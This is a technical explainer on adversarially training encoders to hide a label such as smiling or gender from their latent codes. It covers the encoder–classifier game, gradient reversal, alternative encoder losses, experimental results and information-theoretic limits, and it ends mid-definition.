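# Adversarial removal of a label from a learned encoder: the game with a co-trained classifier and its saddle points

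## Encoders, latent codes and what hiding a label means

In machine learning, an encoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns an input such as a photograph into a list of numbers. This list is the latent code, which later models use in place of the original input. A code often contains facts that someone wants to keep out, such as the gender of a job applicant. Adversarial removal trains an encoder so that its code does not reveal one chosen fact, the hidden label. Engineers train a classifier to recover the label from the code, and in the same training run they adjust the encoder to make that classifier fail. Papers call the hidden label the sensitive, private or nuisance attribute, and the co-trained classifier the adversary, the discriminator or the auxiliary network.

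The technique has four main uses. The first is attribute editing, which aims to change one feature of an image and leave the rest alone. Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) used it in *Adversarial Information Factorization* to add smiles to faces or remove them. The second is adaptation between data domains, where the hidden label is the collection an example came from. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) removed this label in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* so that a classifier trained on labelled reviews of one kind of product could also judge unlabelled reviews of another. The third is fair prediction, the main concern of Edwards and Storkey (2016) in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They encoded census records so that a model could predict income without favouring men or women. The fourth is privacy. Hamm (2016) proposed in *Minimax Filter* that people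 pass their images or recordings through an encoder before releasing them, so that a recipient cannot infer their identity or another sensitive attribute.

### A face encoder and a smile classifier

In the smile case, the input x is a photograph of a face, the encoder turns it into a code z of, say, 100 numbers, and the hidden label s is 1 if the person is smiling and 0 if not. The information about the smile may be in a single entry of z or in a faint pattern across all of them.

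A classifier for s takes z and outputs a probability p that the person is smiling. The simplest kind computes a score a, which is a weighted sum of the entries of z plus a constant b, and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). In *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier of this form against their encoder, using the hidden layer of a small neural network as the code. A neural classifier computes the score through several layers, so it can detect patterns that no weighted sum can express.

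Cross-entropy measures how poorly the classifier's probabilities match the true labels. For one face, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the true label. If p is the probability it gave to smiling, the loss is −log p for a smiling face and −log(1 − p) for one that is not smiling. The loss is about 0.11 when the true label gets a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1, so it is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong. The classifier's overall loss is the average over all faces.

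The natural baseline for that average is the loss of a classifier that ignores the code. If a share π of the people are smiling, the best such classifier outputs p = π for everyone, and its loss is −π log π − (1 − π) log(1 − π). If half the people are smiling, this is log 2, about 0.69. A classifier has learned something about smiles from the code only if its loss on new faces is below this base-rate loss.

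The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and a training step moves each weight slightly against its slope. For a logistic classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − s. A smiling face with p = 0.3 has a slope of −0.7, so the step raises its score. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute slopes from the classifier back to the entries of z, and then to the encoder's weights. The slopes at z show which changes in the code would raise the classifier's loss, and the adversarial method uses them to train the encoder.

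### Independence

A code hides the label exactly when z and s are statistically independent:

P(s = 1 | z) = P(s = 1) for every code z that occurs.

Independence means that the codes of smiling faces have the same distribution as the codes of the others. No classifier can then have a lower expected loss than one that always outputs the base rate π. For a given code z, let r be the share of smiling people among the faces with that code. A classifier that outputs p there has an expected loss of −r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = r. Under independence r equals π everywhere, so the best classifier, however large, outputs the constant π. Conversely, if r differs from π for some codes that occur with positive probability, a classifier that outputs r on those codes and π elsewhere has a lower expected loss than the constant one.

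Accuracy is a worse measure than cross-entropy because it can miss information about the label. Suppose 80% of people in a data set are smiling, and the code splits them into two equal groups, one with 65% smiling and one with 95%. The best guess is "smiling" in both groups, so no classifier gets more than 80% right, the same as without the code. But the code depends on the label, so the best classifier's cross-entropy is about 0.42, lower than the base-rate loss of 0.50. Information about s that remains in z is usually called leakage, and it is there whether or not any particular classifier finds it.

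### Weaker properties that resemble independence

A weaker property than independence is that no linear classifier can predict the label from the code better than a trivial classifier, which ignores the code and predicts each label in proportion to its frequency. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) defines this property for cross-entropy, and *LEACE* (2023) extends it to other losses. A code can have this property and still determine the label completely. Suppose the code has two entries, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the person is smiling exactly when the entries agree. The average code is (0, 0) for both smiling and non-smiling faces, so a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant b, averages b in both groups. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the score, so the average loss within a group cannot be lower than the loss at the group's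 average score. The best linear classifier therefore outputs a constant, while a classifier that multiplies the two entries together is right every time. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, pointed to the same pattern as a reason for using non-linear predictors, since training does not push an encoder to remove a dependence that its opponent cannot detect.

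Even against linear classifiers, the guarantee doesn't cover every measure of success. In the example above, the rule "smiling if the entries add up to more than 1" is linear and right for three of the four codes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore states the definition in terms of convex losses, which include cross-entropy but not the count of wrong answers. It also notes that linear scores can remain informative when judged by how well they rank examples.

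Failure of the co-trained classifier is a weaker condition still, because it concerns one classifier at one moment. Suppose the first entry of the code is positive for smiling faces and negative for the others, and the classifier has learned this. If an update to the encoder reverses the sign of that entry, the classifier is wrong about every face and its loss rises above 0.69. The code still contains the same information, and a new classifier trained with the encoder frozen would recover the smile. A loss well above the base rate is a sign that the classifier has fallen behind the encoder, since it could do better by outputting a constant. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, state the condition that the classifier's loss indicates how different the two groups of codes are, provided that its weights are optimal. Edwards and Storkey considered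 it unrealistic to expect optimal weights during training. Creswell and colleagues treat training as complete when the co-trained classifier is "maximally confused", which means the code is independent of the label only if that classifier is close to the best possible.

Fairness research often aims instead to make a downstream model's decisions independent of s. This goal is usually formalized as demographic parity, which Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, define through the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. For example, a model that picks photographs for a brochure satisfies parity if it picks the same share of smiling and unsmiling faces. If z is independent of s, every model that sees only z satisfies parity, because anything computed from z is also independent of s. But parity for one model does not guarantee that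 z is independent of s. A model that picks by hair colour may satisfy parity even if the first entry of z records whether the face is smiling, and another model could use that entry to pick by smile.

Edwards and Storkey prove a version of the guarantee for imperfect hiding. If the downstream model belongs to a given family of classifiers, the gap in its acceptance rates between groups cannot exceed the largest gap that any member of the family produces. So if even the best member can barely separate the groups using the code, every other member's gap is small too. This is a large part of the appeal of hiding the label in the code instead of correcting one model's decisions. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) describes the result as data that other parties may in principle reuse without risk of disparate outcomes, though the benefit depends critically on how much of the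 association the encoder has removed.

Independence between z and s hides s only from someone who sees z alone. Let s and z be independent coin flips, and let a third variable y be 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. The code z then carries no information about s, but anyone who knows both z and y can work out s exactly. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes guarding a label across the whole data set from guarding it within each group of examples that share a task label.

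### Why deleting the label is not enough

Dropping s from the input and training an ordinary encoder does not hide s, because other features carry the same information, which, as Edwards and Storkey put it, can "leak" back into decisions. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much remains by training models to predict a protected attribute from all the other features. They reported the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the Adult data set of census records, the other features predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93 and marital status with 0.99. A network predicted gender from chest X-rays, which contain no gender field, with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC was lower, at 0.69, for ethnicity in the Compas data on reoffending.

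A photograph has no separate column for a smile that could be deleted, and covering the mouth is the nearest equivalent. In *Impact of face masks and sunglasses on emotion recognition in South Koreans*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2022) showed 39 people a set of faces, each with one of seven expressions and some with a surgical mask edited on. Viewers recognised 92% of the happy faces without a mask and 84% with one, where guessing would give about 14%. Covering the mouth, the most informative region for happiness, lowered recognition by eight percentage points. The expressions were posed and the viewers were human, so these numbers are only a rough guide to what a classifier could do. Hamm similarly observes that blurring can disguise a face but leave gender or race recognisable.

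Ceccon and colleagues repeatedly removed the feature most correlated with the protected attribute and retrained the model, until its predictions were no better than chance. This works on tabular data, but each deletion also discards any other useful information in the feature. An encoder can in principle keep part of a feature and drop the rest.

### The constant code and the task term

An encoder can hide s perfectly by outputting the same code z for every photograph, or random numbers unrelated to the photograph, but z is then independent of everything else too. Edwards and Storkey point out this trivial solution, as does Hamm, and all three deal with it by adding a task term to the encoder's objective that rewards keeping useful information. The task can be reconstruction, where a second network, the decoder, rebuilds x from z and the objective penalizes the squared error. It can also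 be prediction, where a second classifier predicts a task label y, such as income, from z. A weight sets how much the task counts relative to hiding s.

The two aims can conflict. In the Adult data as Ceccon and colleagues use them, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have a high income, and men make up 68% of the records. A model working from a code that is independent of gender must predict high income at the same rate for men and women. Whatever that rate is, the model misclassifies at least 6% of the people, even if the original records determine income perfectly.

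Creswell and colleagues avoided this conflict in image editing. A decoder cannot reconstruct a smiling face from a code with no information about the smile, so they gave the decoder the smile label separately, as one extra number alongside z. To edit a photograph, one encodes it, sets that number to 0 or 1 and decodes. When they used this method to remove smiles from faces, an independent classifier judged the edit successful for 98% of the images. An earlier model of similar design, without adversarial training against the smile, succeeded on only 22% at the same reconstruction error, probably because its decoder took the smile from z and ignored the extra number. The result is good evidence that adversarial training removed the smile from the part of z that the decoder relies on, but weaker evidence that z is independent of the smile, because a trace could remain in z without spoiling the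 edited image.

### Where the idea comes from

The oldest version is Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation, which appeared in a 1991 technical report and then in a 1992 article. Each entry of the code has its own predictor, a network that estimates the entry from all the others, and the encoder learns to make those estimates fail. Each entry therefore serves as the hidden label for the rest, in place of an outside label, and the goal is a code whose entries are all independent of one another. Schmidhuber already used the modern criterion that the other entries should allow no better prediction than a constant does. To guard against constant codes, the article pairs this criterion with terms that reward informative entries or accurate reconstruction. A later retrospective, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019), relates the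 method to generative adversarial networks, the 2014 technique in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

The form with an outside label dates from 2014, when Ganin and Lempitsky and then Ajakan and colleagues published domain-adversarial training. The two groups combined their work in the 2015 article by Ganin and colleagues. They were motivated by a bound from learning theory, which limits a classifier's error on a new domain to its error on the old one plus a measure of how well the two domains can be told apart. In a paper first posted in 2015, Edwards and Storkey adopted the method, replaced the domain with a sensitive attribute and credited both lines of work. On census and hospital records, their codes balanced accuracy and parity better than an earlier, non-adversarial method of learning fair representations did, across most of the trade-offs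 they tried.

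## The game between encoder and classifier, and how it is trained

Adversarial training of an encoder is a game in which the classifier's updates lower its cross-entropy and the updates of the encoder, trained alongside it, raise that same cross-entropy.

### The objective

Let θ stand for the encoder's weights and f_θ(x) for the code that the encoder produces from an input x. Let φ stand for the classifier's weights and q_φ(s | z) for the probability that the classifier gives to label s when its input is the code z. The cross-entropy is then

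L(θ, φ) = average over the training examples of −log q_φ(s | f_θ(x)).

Both sets of weights affect L, since φ determines how the classifier scores a code and θ determines what the code is. The task term, which discourages a constant code, is a loss T(θ, ω) that is low when the code retains useful information. Here ω stands for the weights of the network that performs the task. The payoff of the whole game is

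V(θ, ω, φ) = λ L(θ, φ) − T(θ, ω).

The classifier minimises V, while the encoder and the task network maximise it together:

max over θ and ω of [min over φ of V(θ, ω, φ)].

The task loss does not depend on φ, so the classifier minimises V by minimising L. The weight λ determines how much extra task loss the encoder will accept to raise the classifier's loss. With λ = 0.5, a change that raises the classifier's loss by 0.2 benefits the encoder only if it raises the task loss by less than 0.1. The game is zero-sum because any change in V that helps one side hurts the other by the same amount.

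Ganin and colleagues write the same game with the signs reversed, so their encoder minimises T − λL and their classifier maximises it. Edwards and Storkey measure dependence by minus the cross-entropy, so their classifier also maximises. The choice of signs does not change the direction in which either network moves.

### Two forms of task term

For reconstruction, T is the average squared error ‖x − g_ω(z)‖², where g_ω is the decoder. For prediction, T is the average of −log r_ω(y | z), where r_ω is the network that predicts the task label y.

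Edwards and Storkey's objective can include both reconstruction and prediction, weighted by α and γ, along with a term for hiding the label, weighted by β. They suggest setting α to zero if the code will serve only one prediction task, and γ to zero if there is no such task. Only the prediction term uses the task label y, so examples without one can still contribute to the other two terms. In their fairness experiments they fixed α at 0.05 and tried 100 random settings, with β between 0 and 50 and γ between 0 and 10. On the census records, raising β relative to γ narrowed the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates roughly linearly up to a point, after which raising it further had little effect.

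Edwards and Storkey removed text from photographs using reconstruction as the only task alongside the adversarial game. They wrote text at random places on half of the training faces, and the hidden label recorded whether an image had text on it. The co-trained classifier took the decoder's output image as input, rather than an intermediate code. The network therefore had to produce an image close to its input that gave no sign of whether text had been there. Training did not require pairs of the same face with and without text, although they used some pairs to choose settings and test the result. The output faces looked plausible, but zooming in revealed artefacts.

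In domain adaptation the task is to predict y, but only one of the two collections includes y. Ganin and colleagues therefore average the task loss over the labelled collection and the classifier's loss over both. In their image experiments, each batch of 128 pictures contained 64 from each collection.

### Alternating updates

A code with a single entry shows how each player uses the gradient. Suppose the classifier's score is a = wz + b, with w = 2 and b = 0, and a smiling face has the code z = 0.5. The score is then 1, the predicted probability of smiling is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27. Multiplying −0.27 by z gives the slope for w, −0.13. The classifier steps against this slope, so w rises and the prediction improves. Multiplying −0.27 by w gives the slope for z, −0.54. The encoder steps along this slope, so z falls towards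 values that the classifier scores as not smiling.

Edwards and Storkey give the two players separate turns. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples and encode them.
2. Run the decoder, the task predictor and the co-trained classifier on the codes.
3. Compute the three losses and add them up with their weights.
4. If it is the classifier's turn, change φ to lower the cross-entropy and leave all other weights alone. If it is the encoder's turn, change θ and ω to raise V and leave φ alone.
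5. Pass the turn to the other side and draw a new batch.

Each batch updates only one side. When the encoder is updated, gradients pass backward through the classifier's layers, but the classifier's weights stay fixed. The printed pseudocode swaps the names of the two sets of weights in its update lines, but the accompanying text assigns them as above.

The game is defined using the lowest loss that any φ could reach against the current encoder. Finding that loss would mean retraining the classifier fully after each change to θ, so alternating training uses the current classifier instead of the best one. Edwards and Storkey call the method a heuristic and offer no guarantee of convergence. They sometimes got better results by skipping the classifier's update when its accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's update when the classifier's accuracy was below 60%.

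### The gradient reversal layer

Ganin and Lempitsky updated both players in one backward pass with ordinary network training tools. They placed a gradient reversal layer, which has no trainable weights, between the encoder and the classifier. On the forward pass the layer outputs its input unchanged, and on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ. They call it a "pseudo-function" because no true mathematical function does both.

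In one training step, the batch passes through the encoder, and the codes go both to the task predictor and, through the reversal layer, to the classifier. The program adds T and L and backpropagates from the sum, and every weight then moves downhill on the gradient it receives. The classifier lies beyond the reversal layer, so its gradient has the normal sign and its loss falls. In the example above, the gradient at the code is −0.54 when it reaches the layer and 0.54λ when it leaves. A downhill step on 0.54λ lowers z, which raises the classifier's loss. With a learning rate μ, the full set of updates is

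θ ← θ − μ(∂T/∂θ − λ ∂L/∂θ),
ω ← ω − μ ∂T/∂ω,
φ ← φ − μ ∂L/∂φ.

Without the minus sign in front of λ, the encoder would make the two domains easier for the classifier to tell apart. Training with a reversal layer uses the same gradients as alternating training but updates all the weights at once, whereas in alternating training each network's update uses the other's latest weights.

At the start of training the classifier has learned nothing, so its gradients are mostly noise. For this reason both articles raise λ gradually, from 0 towards 1, according to

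λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10t)) − 1,

where t is the share of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway mark. Ganin and colleagues apply the schedule only to the encoder's gradient. The classifier's own updates have a constant weight of 1, so that it trains as fast as the task predictor while the encoder is still under little pressure. They did not tune the schedule.

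In one of Ganin and Lempitsky's tests, the labelled collection contained handwritten digits on a plain background, and the other collection contained digits blended into colour photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits classified 57% of the blended ones correctly. Adding the reversal layer raised this to 81%, while training on blended digits with their labels gave 99%. The method did not improve transfer from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. These accuracies measure how well a classifier transfers between collections, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the codes hide which collection an image came from.

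### Adversarial Information Factorization

Creswell and colleagues build the game into a variational autoencoder for editing faces. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each entry of the code and draws the entry at random from the corresponding normal distribution. A penalty keeps these distributions close to a standard normal one. Creswell and colleagues split the encoder into one part that outputs the code z and another that outputs ŝ, an estimate of whether the person is smiling. The decoder receives both z and ŝ, but the co-trained classifier, which they call the auxiliary network, receives only z. They also train an image discriminator to tell decoded pictures from real photographs, but only to improve image quality.

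The encoder minimises

L_rec + αL_KL + ρL_class − δL_gan − L_aux.

L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_KL is the penalty on the code's distribution. L_class is the cross-entropy of the estimate ŝ against the true label. L_gan is the image discriminator's loss, which the encoder and decoder are both trained to raise. L_aux, called L above, is the auxiliary network's cross-entropy and has a weight of 1. The decoder minimises L_rec − δL_gan, while the discriminator and the auxiliary network each minimise their own loss. Creswell and colleagues also tested an optional term for the encoder and decoder, called the re-encoding term in the table below, which penalises a wrong label estimate when the reconstructed image is passed back through the encoder.

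The decoder needs information about whether the person is smiling, and the other loss terms encourage the encoder to put that information in ŝ. Putting it in z lowers L_aux, which penalizes the encoder, while L_class makes ŝ an accurate source of it. Each training step runs one forward pass through all the networks, then updates each network on its own loss.

Creswell and colleagues tested which terms mattered by removing them one at a time in models trained on CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces. They decoded each test photograph of a smiling person with the label set to 0 and then to 1, and used an independent classifier to count how many images had the requested expression. They ran the comparison with both a plain convolutional network and a residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers.

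| Network | Terms included | Not smiling at label 0 | Smiling at label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | L_aux | 81.3% | 100% |
| Plain | L_aux and re-encoding | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Plain | neither | 18.8% | 81.3% |
| Plain | re-encoding only | 0% | 100% |
| Residual | L_aux | 98% | 100% |
| Residual | L_aux and re-encoding | 96% | 100% |
| Residual | neither | 28% | 91% |
| Residual | re-encoding only | 33% | 96% |

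In the plain network without L_aux, the two percentages add up to about 100, as one would expect if the decoder ignored the label. It would then produce the same image at both settings, and the classifier would count that image as either smiling or not. In the residual network without L_aux, the label had some effect, but only 28% of faces lost their smile. Adding L_aux raised this to 98% and slightly lowered the reconstruction error, from 0.013 to 0.011. Since the rest of the model stayed the same, this tests the adversarial term more cleanly than the comparison with the earlier model, which reached 22% and had no part for estimating the label.

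The plain network's percentages are all multiples of 1/16, which suggests a very small test set. The apparent gain from the re-encoding term, from 81.3% to 93.8%, could therefore be a difference of only two faces. Creswell and colleagues see no clear benefit from the term. Increasing the penalty on the code's distribution from α = 0.005 to α = 0.1 made every edit in the residual network succeed but raised the reconstruction error from 0.011 to 0.020.

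The accuracy of ŝ is weak evidence of what remains in z, because in the ablation by Creswell and colleagues the estimate was right for 92% of faces with L_aux and 91% without it. They also cite this accuracy, which was higher than a leading classifier's on six of ten facial attributes, as evidence that the model separates the attribute from the rest of the face.

Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, later found much less benefit from the adversarial term when they compared a variational autoencoder that receives the true label with a version that adds the adversarial loss. When the requested attribute was glasses, a classifier detected it in 96.0% of images edited by the plain model and 95.2% of those edited by the adversarial one. For facial hair, the figures were 88.9% and 88.0%. The plain model left little room for improvement, probably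 because the penalty on the distribution of the code z discourages the encoder from storing information there. If the decoder gets the label separately, the encoder can reduce the penalty by leaving the label out of z. This effect depends on the penalty's weight, so the adversarial term may be essential in some autoencoders and nearly redundant in others.

### Fader Networks

*Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) edits faces with a simpler design. It has no image discriminator and no label estimate, and the decoder receives the true label during training. The encoder reduces a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels to 2,048 numbers, and the label is added at every layer of the decoder. One model can handle several attributes, since the co-trained classifier only needs an extra output for each. Training uses labels of 0 and 1, but a user can enter values in between to control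 how strongly an attribute appears.

Lample and colleagues also alternate between the players, but both take a step on the same batch. They update the classifier first, then update the encoder and decoder using the classifier's new weights. The hiding weight rises linearly from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps. They describe this schedule as critical, because without it the classifier's loss affected the encoder too strongly even at low weights. The final value isn't comparable to Ganin and Lempitsky's 1, because it multiplies a loss that is balanced against a pixel error. Too large a weight produces blurry images, and too small a weight lets the decoder ignore the label.

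When the model added or removed a smile, 97.1% of human raters' answers matched the new expression, but raters judged the image to be a real photograph in only 31.4% of answers. They did so in 75.2% of answers for unedited reconstructions and 87.0% for untouched photographs. When the model opened or closed the mouth, fewer answers matched the edit (66.2%), but more accepted the image as real (79.0%). Creswell and colleagues report a similar match rate of 98%, but theirs comes from a classifier, so the two figures can't be used to rank the methods.

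One experiment compares giving the decoder a true label with giving it an estimate. Carbajal, Richter and Gerkmann (2021), in *Disentanglement Learning for Variational Autoencoders Applied to Audio-Visual Speech Enhancement*, adapted the two-part encoder to clean up noisy recordings, with a label for whether someone is speaking at a given moment. The average signal-to-distortion ratio (higher is better) was 5.1 decibels when the decoder received the true label in training and 5.8 when it received the encoder's estimate, a probability between 0 and 1. They conclude that the estimate is crucial for separating the label from the code.

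### Three losses for the encoder

Lample and colleagues also depart from the zero-sum game. Their encoder does not maximise the classifier's cross-entropy on the true label but minimises its cross-entropy on the wrong one. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, the encoder can minimise any of these losses:

- the negated cross-entropy, log p;
- the flipped-label loss, −log(1 − p);
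- the maximum-entropy loss, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is lowest when the classifier is most uncertain.

The classifier minimises −log p in every case. A gradient reversal layer can implement only the negated cross-entropy objective for the encoder, because it passes the classifier's gradient to the encoder with the sign changed. The other two objectives need a separate encoder loss.

The next table gives the slope of each loss with respect to the classifier's score for the true label. The slopes differ in size and sign. A positive slope means that the encoder's step lowers that score.

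| Probability of the true label | Negated cross-entropy | Flipped label | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

When the classifier is confident and correct, the negated cross-entropy gives the encoder almost no gradient, even though the code then reveals the most about the label. The flipped-label loss gives a gradient about a hundred times as large. Ganin and Lempitsky noted that this could help early in training when the domains are very different, but it brought no significant improvement in their experiments.

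When the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.5, it is guessing, but the negated and flipped-label losses still push it towards the wrong answer. The maximum-entropy loss stops pushing at 0.5, and below 0.5 it pushes the probability back up. This difference matters because the label can still be recovered from a classifier that is reliably wrong. Suppose the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.1 for every face. Its cross-entropy is 2.30, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Replacing each output p with 1 − p raises the true label's probability to 0.9 and lowers the cross-entropy to 0.11.

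With the classifier's weights held fixed, the negated and flipped-label losses are both lower when the classifier is reliably wrong than when it guesses. The negated cross-entropy is −2.30 for the reliably wrong classifier and −0.69 for the guessing one, and the flipped-label loss is 0.11 and 0.69, respectively. The maximum-entropy loss is instead lower for guessing, at −0.69 compared with −0.33. In the zero-sum game, the encoder does not benefit from wrong answers for long, because the classifier learns the inverted pattern. A classifier that always made the best use of the code could never be reliably wrong.

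With more than two labels, the cross-entropy also doesn't depend on how a prediction divides probability among the wrong ones. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) compares two predictions over three labels, of which the first is correct: (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Both give the true label the same probability, so their cross-entropy is the same, about 1.11, and the encoder's zero-sum objective doesn't favour either. If the labels are equally common, only the even prediction is uninformative, because the uneven one makes the second label about half as likely as usual and the third one and a half times as likely. The entropy, which is the average of −log of the probabilities weighted by those same probabilities, is 1.01 for the uneven prediction and 1.10 for the even one. Roy and Boddeti therefore have the encoder maximise entropy.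 The encoder's step then doesn't use the hidden label s, so it can also train on examples without a recorded s, though the classifier still needs labelled ones.

Maximum entropy measures the uncertainty of only one classifier, which an encoder can raise without removing the label. If the classifier's score depends only on the first entry of the code, setting that entry to zero for every face can bring all its predictions to 0.5 while the second entry still records the smile. The encoder is then not trained to clear the second entry until the classifier starts using it. The loss also favours even predictions when the labels are not equally common, although a classifier with no information about the label should then output the base rate. Roy and Boddeti derive an even prediction as the encoder's optimum when the hidden label and the task label are independent. But the best classifier's predictions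 must average out to the labels' true frequencies, so the result can hold only for equally common labels.

To compare the losses, Roy and Boddeti froze each encoder after training and trained a fresh classifier to recover the hidden label from its codes. On face photographs lit from five directions, the fresh classifier identified the direction 57% of the time after zero-sum training and 40% after maximum-entropy training (guessing would give about 20%). Accuracy at identifying the person from the codes was 89% for both methods. However, the zero-sum figures come from an earlier article, so other differences in training may have contributed. On German credit records, the fresh classifier recovered gender with 80.2% accuracy after zero-sum training, no lower than from the original data, and 72.7% after maximum-entropy training. On the Adult census records, the accuracies were 67.7% and 65.5%,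 which do not show a difference between the methods because always answering "man" would be right about 68% of the time.

Carbajal and colleagues also argue for entropy, saying that the negated cross-entropy does not leave the classifier unable to predict the label. In their comparison, the choice made little difference. When the decoder received the true label, both losses gave an average of 5.1 decibels. Maximum entropy did slightly better in steady noise (6.8 against 6.4) and slightly worse in changing noise (4.3 against 4.4).

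## What the encoder learns against a perfect classifier

During training, the encoder competes with a classifier that is still learning. The game is easier to analyse if the classifier is perfect, meaning that it makes the best possible prediction from whatever codes the encoder produces. The encoder then moves first and the classifier responds, so the classifier's loss depends only on the encoder. That loss is a standard quantity in information theory, so one can work out what the encoder removes and what else is lost as a result. This analysis does not show whether two networks in training ever reach the solution it describes.

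### The best classifier and its loss

For each code z, the best classifier outputs p(s | z), the true probability of each label given that code. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, derive this result, and Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, also work out how much worse any other classifier does. If S and Z are the label and code of a randomly chosen person, a classifier that outputs q(s | z) has the cross-entropy

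L = H(S | Z) + average over codes of KL(p(s | z) ‖ q(s | z)).

The conditional entropy H(S | Z) is the average of −log p(s | z), and it measures the uncertainty about the label given the code. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from predicting with q when the true probabilities are p, and it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Only the KL term depends on the classifier, so a perfect classifier reduces it to zero and has a loss of H(S | Z).

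The entropy H(S) is the average of −log p(s), the uncertainty about the label without any code, and it equals the base-rate loss. The mutual information between the code and the label is the difference:

I(Z; S) = H(S) − H(S | Z).

A perfect classifier's loss is H(S | Z), which equals H(S) − I(Z; S). The data fix H(S), so an encoder that maximises this loss minimises I(Z; S), which is zero exactly when z and s are independent. If the task is to predict y and the task network is also perfect, its loss is H(Y | Z), and the game reduces to choosing an encoder that maximises λH(S | Z) − H(Y | Z).

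With logarithms to base 2, these quantities are in bits. The loss uses natural logarithms, in which one bit equals 0.69. Suppose half the people are smiling and the code splits them into two equal groups, one with 60% smiling and one with 40%. The best guess from the code is right 60% of the time. H(S) is 1 bit and H(S | Z) is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits, so the code leaks about 0.03 bits. In natural logarithms, the perfect classifier's loss is 0.673 instead of 0.693, a difference that is easy to miss in a noisy training run.

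Mutual information is an average, so it does not show how the leak is spread across people. A code that reveals the smile label with certainty for 2.9% of people, and nothing about anyone else, also leaks about 0.03 bits. This code may be much worse for privacy than one that makes every guess slightly better.

### From uncertainty to wrong guesses

A person whose data are at stake may care less about bits than about how often a stranger guesses correctly. Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a label with two values. Let someone guess s from z, perhaps with some added randomness but with no other information about s, and let e be their error rate. The guess cannot contain more information about s than z does, so the uncertainty about s given the guess is at least H(S | Z). But anyone who knows the guess and also knows whether it is wrong can work out s. The uncertainty about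 s given the guess is therefore at most the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong, which is at most h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Together these give

h(e) ≥ H(S | Z).

For the 60% code, h(e) must be at least 0.971, so e must be at least 0.4, which is exactly the error of the best guess. To get an explicit formula, Zhao and colleagues replace the condition on h(e) with a weaker one, e ≥ H/(2 log₂(6/H)), where H is H(S | Z). This bound is loose. It guarantees an error of only 18% for the 60% code, and only 19% for a balanced label that the code hides completely, even though every guess is then wrong half the time.

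The guarantee also requires the true value of H(S | Z). In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead used the loss of the best adversary they found in training. An imperfect classifier's loss is higher than H(S | Z), so the resulting figure can overstate the protection.

### What a limited classifier measures

These results assume that the classifier has unlimited capacity, meaning it can represent any function from codes to probabilities, and that its loss is averaged over the whole population instead of a training sample. A real classifier's architecture limits it to one family of functions, such as linear classifiers or networks with two hidden layers.

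*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines counterparts of entropy and mutual information for a family of classifiers V. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V achieves when predicting the label S from the code Z. It equals H(S | Z) if V contains every possible classifier, and a smaller family can only raise it. V-information is the amount by which seeing the code lowers the V-entropy. An encoder trained against the best member of V therefore minimises V-information, which may be zero even when the mutual information is large.

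In the earlier code with two entries, each +1 or −1, the person is smiling exactly when the entries agree. The V-information for linear classifiers is zero, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If a later layer multiplies the two entries, the V-information of its output rises to 1 bit. Mutual information cannot increase this way, because processing a code never adds information about the label. Xu and colleagues compare the effect to decrypting a message, which makes information usable without creating any. A code that hides a label from a small classifier may therefore no longer hide it once someone adds a few layers. However, V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information. For many families of classifiers, the estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

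Domain adaptation uses a different measure, based on right and wrong answers instead of cross-entropy. This is the H-divergence, in which H stands for the family of classifiers and not for entropy. As Ganin and colleagues define it, applied here to codes, it is

d = 2 × the largest value, over classifiers η in the family, of |P(η(z) = 1 | s = 1) − P(η(z) = 1 | s = 0)|.

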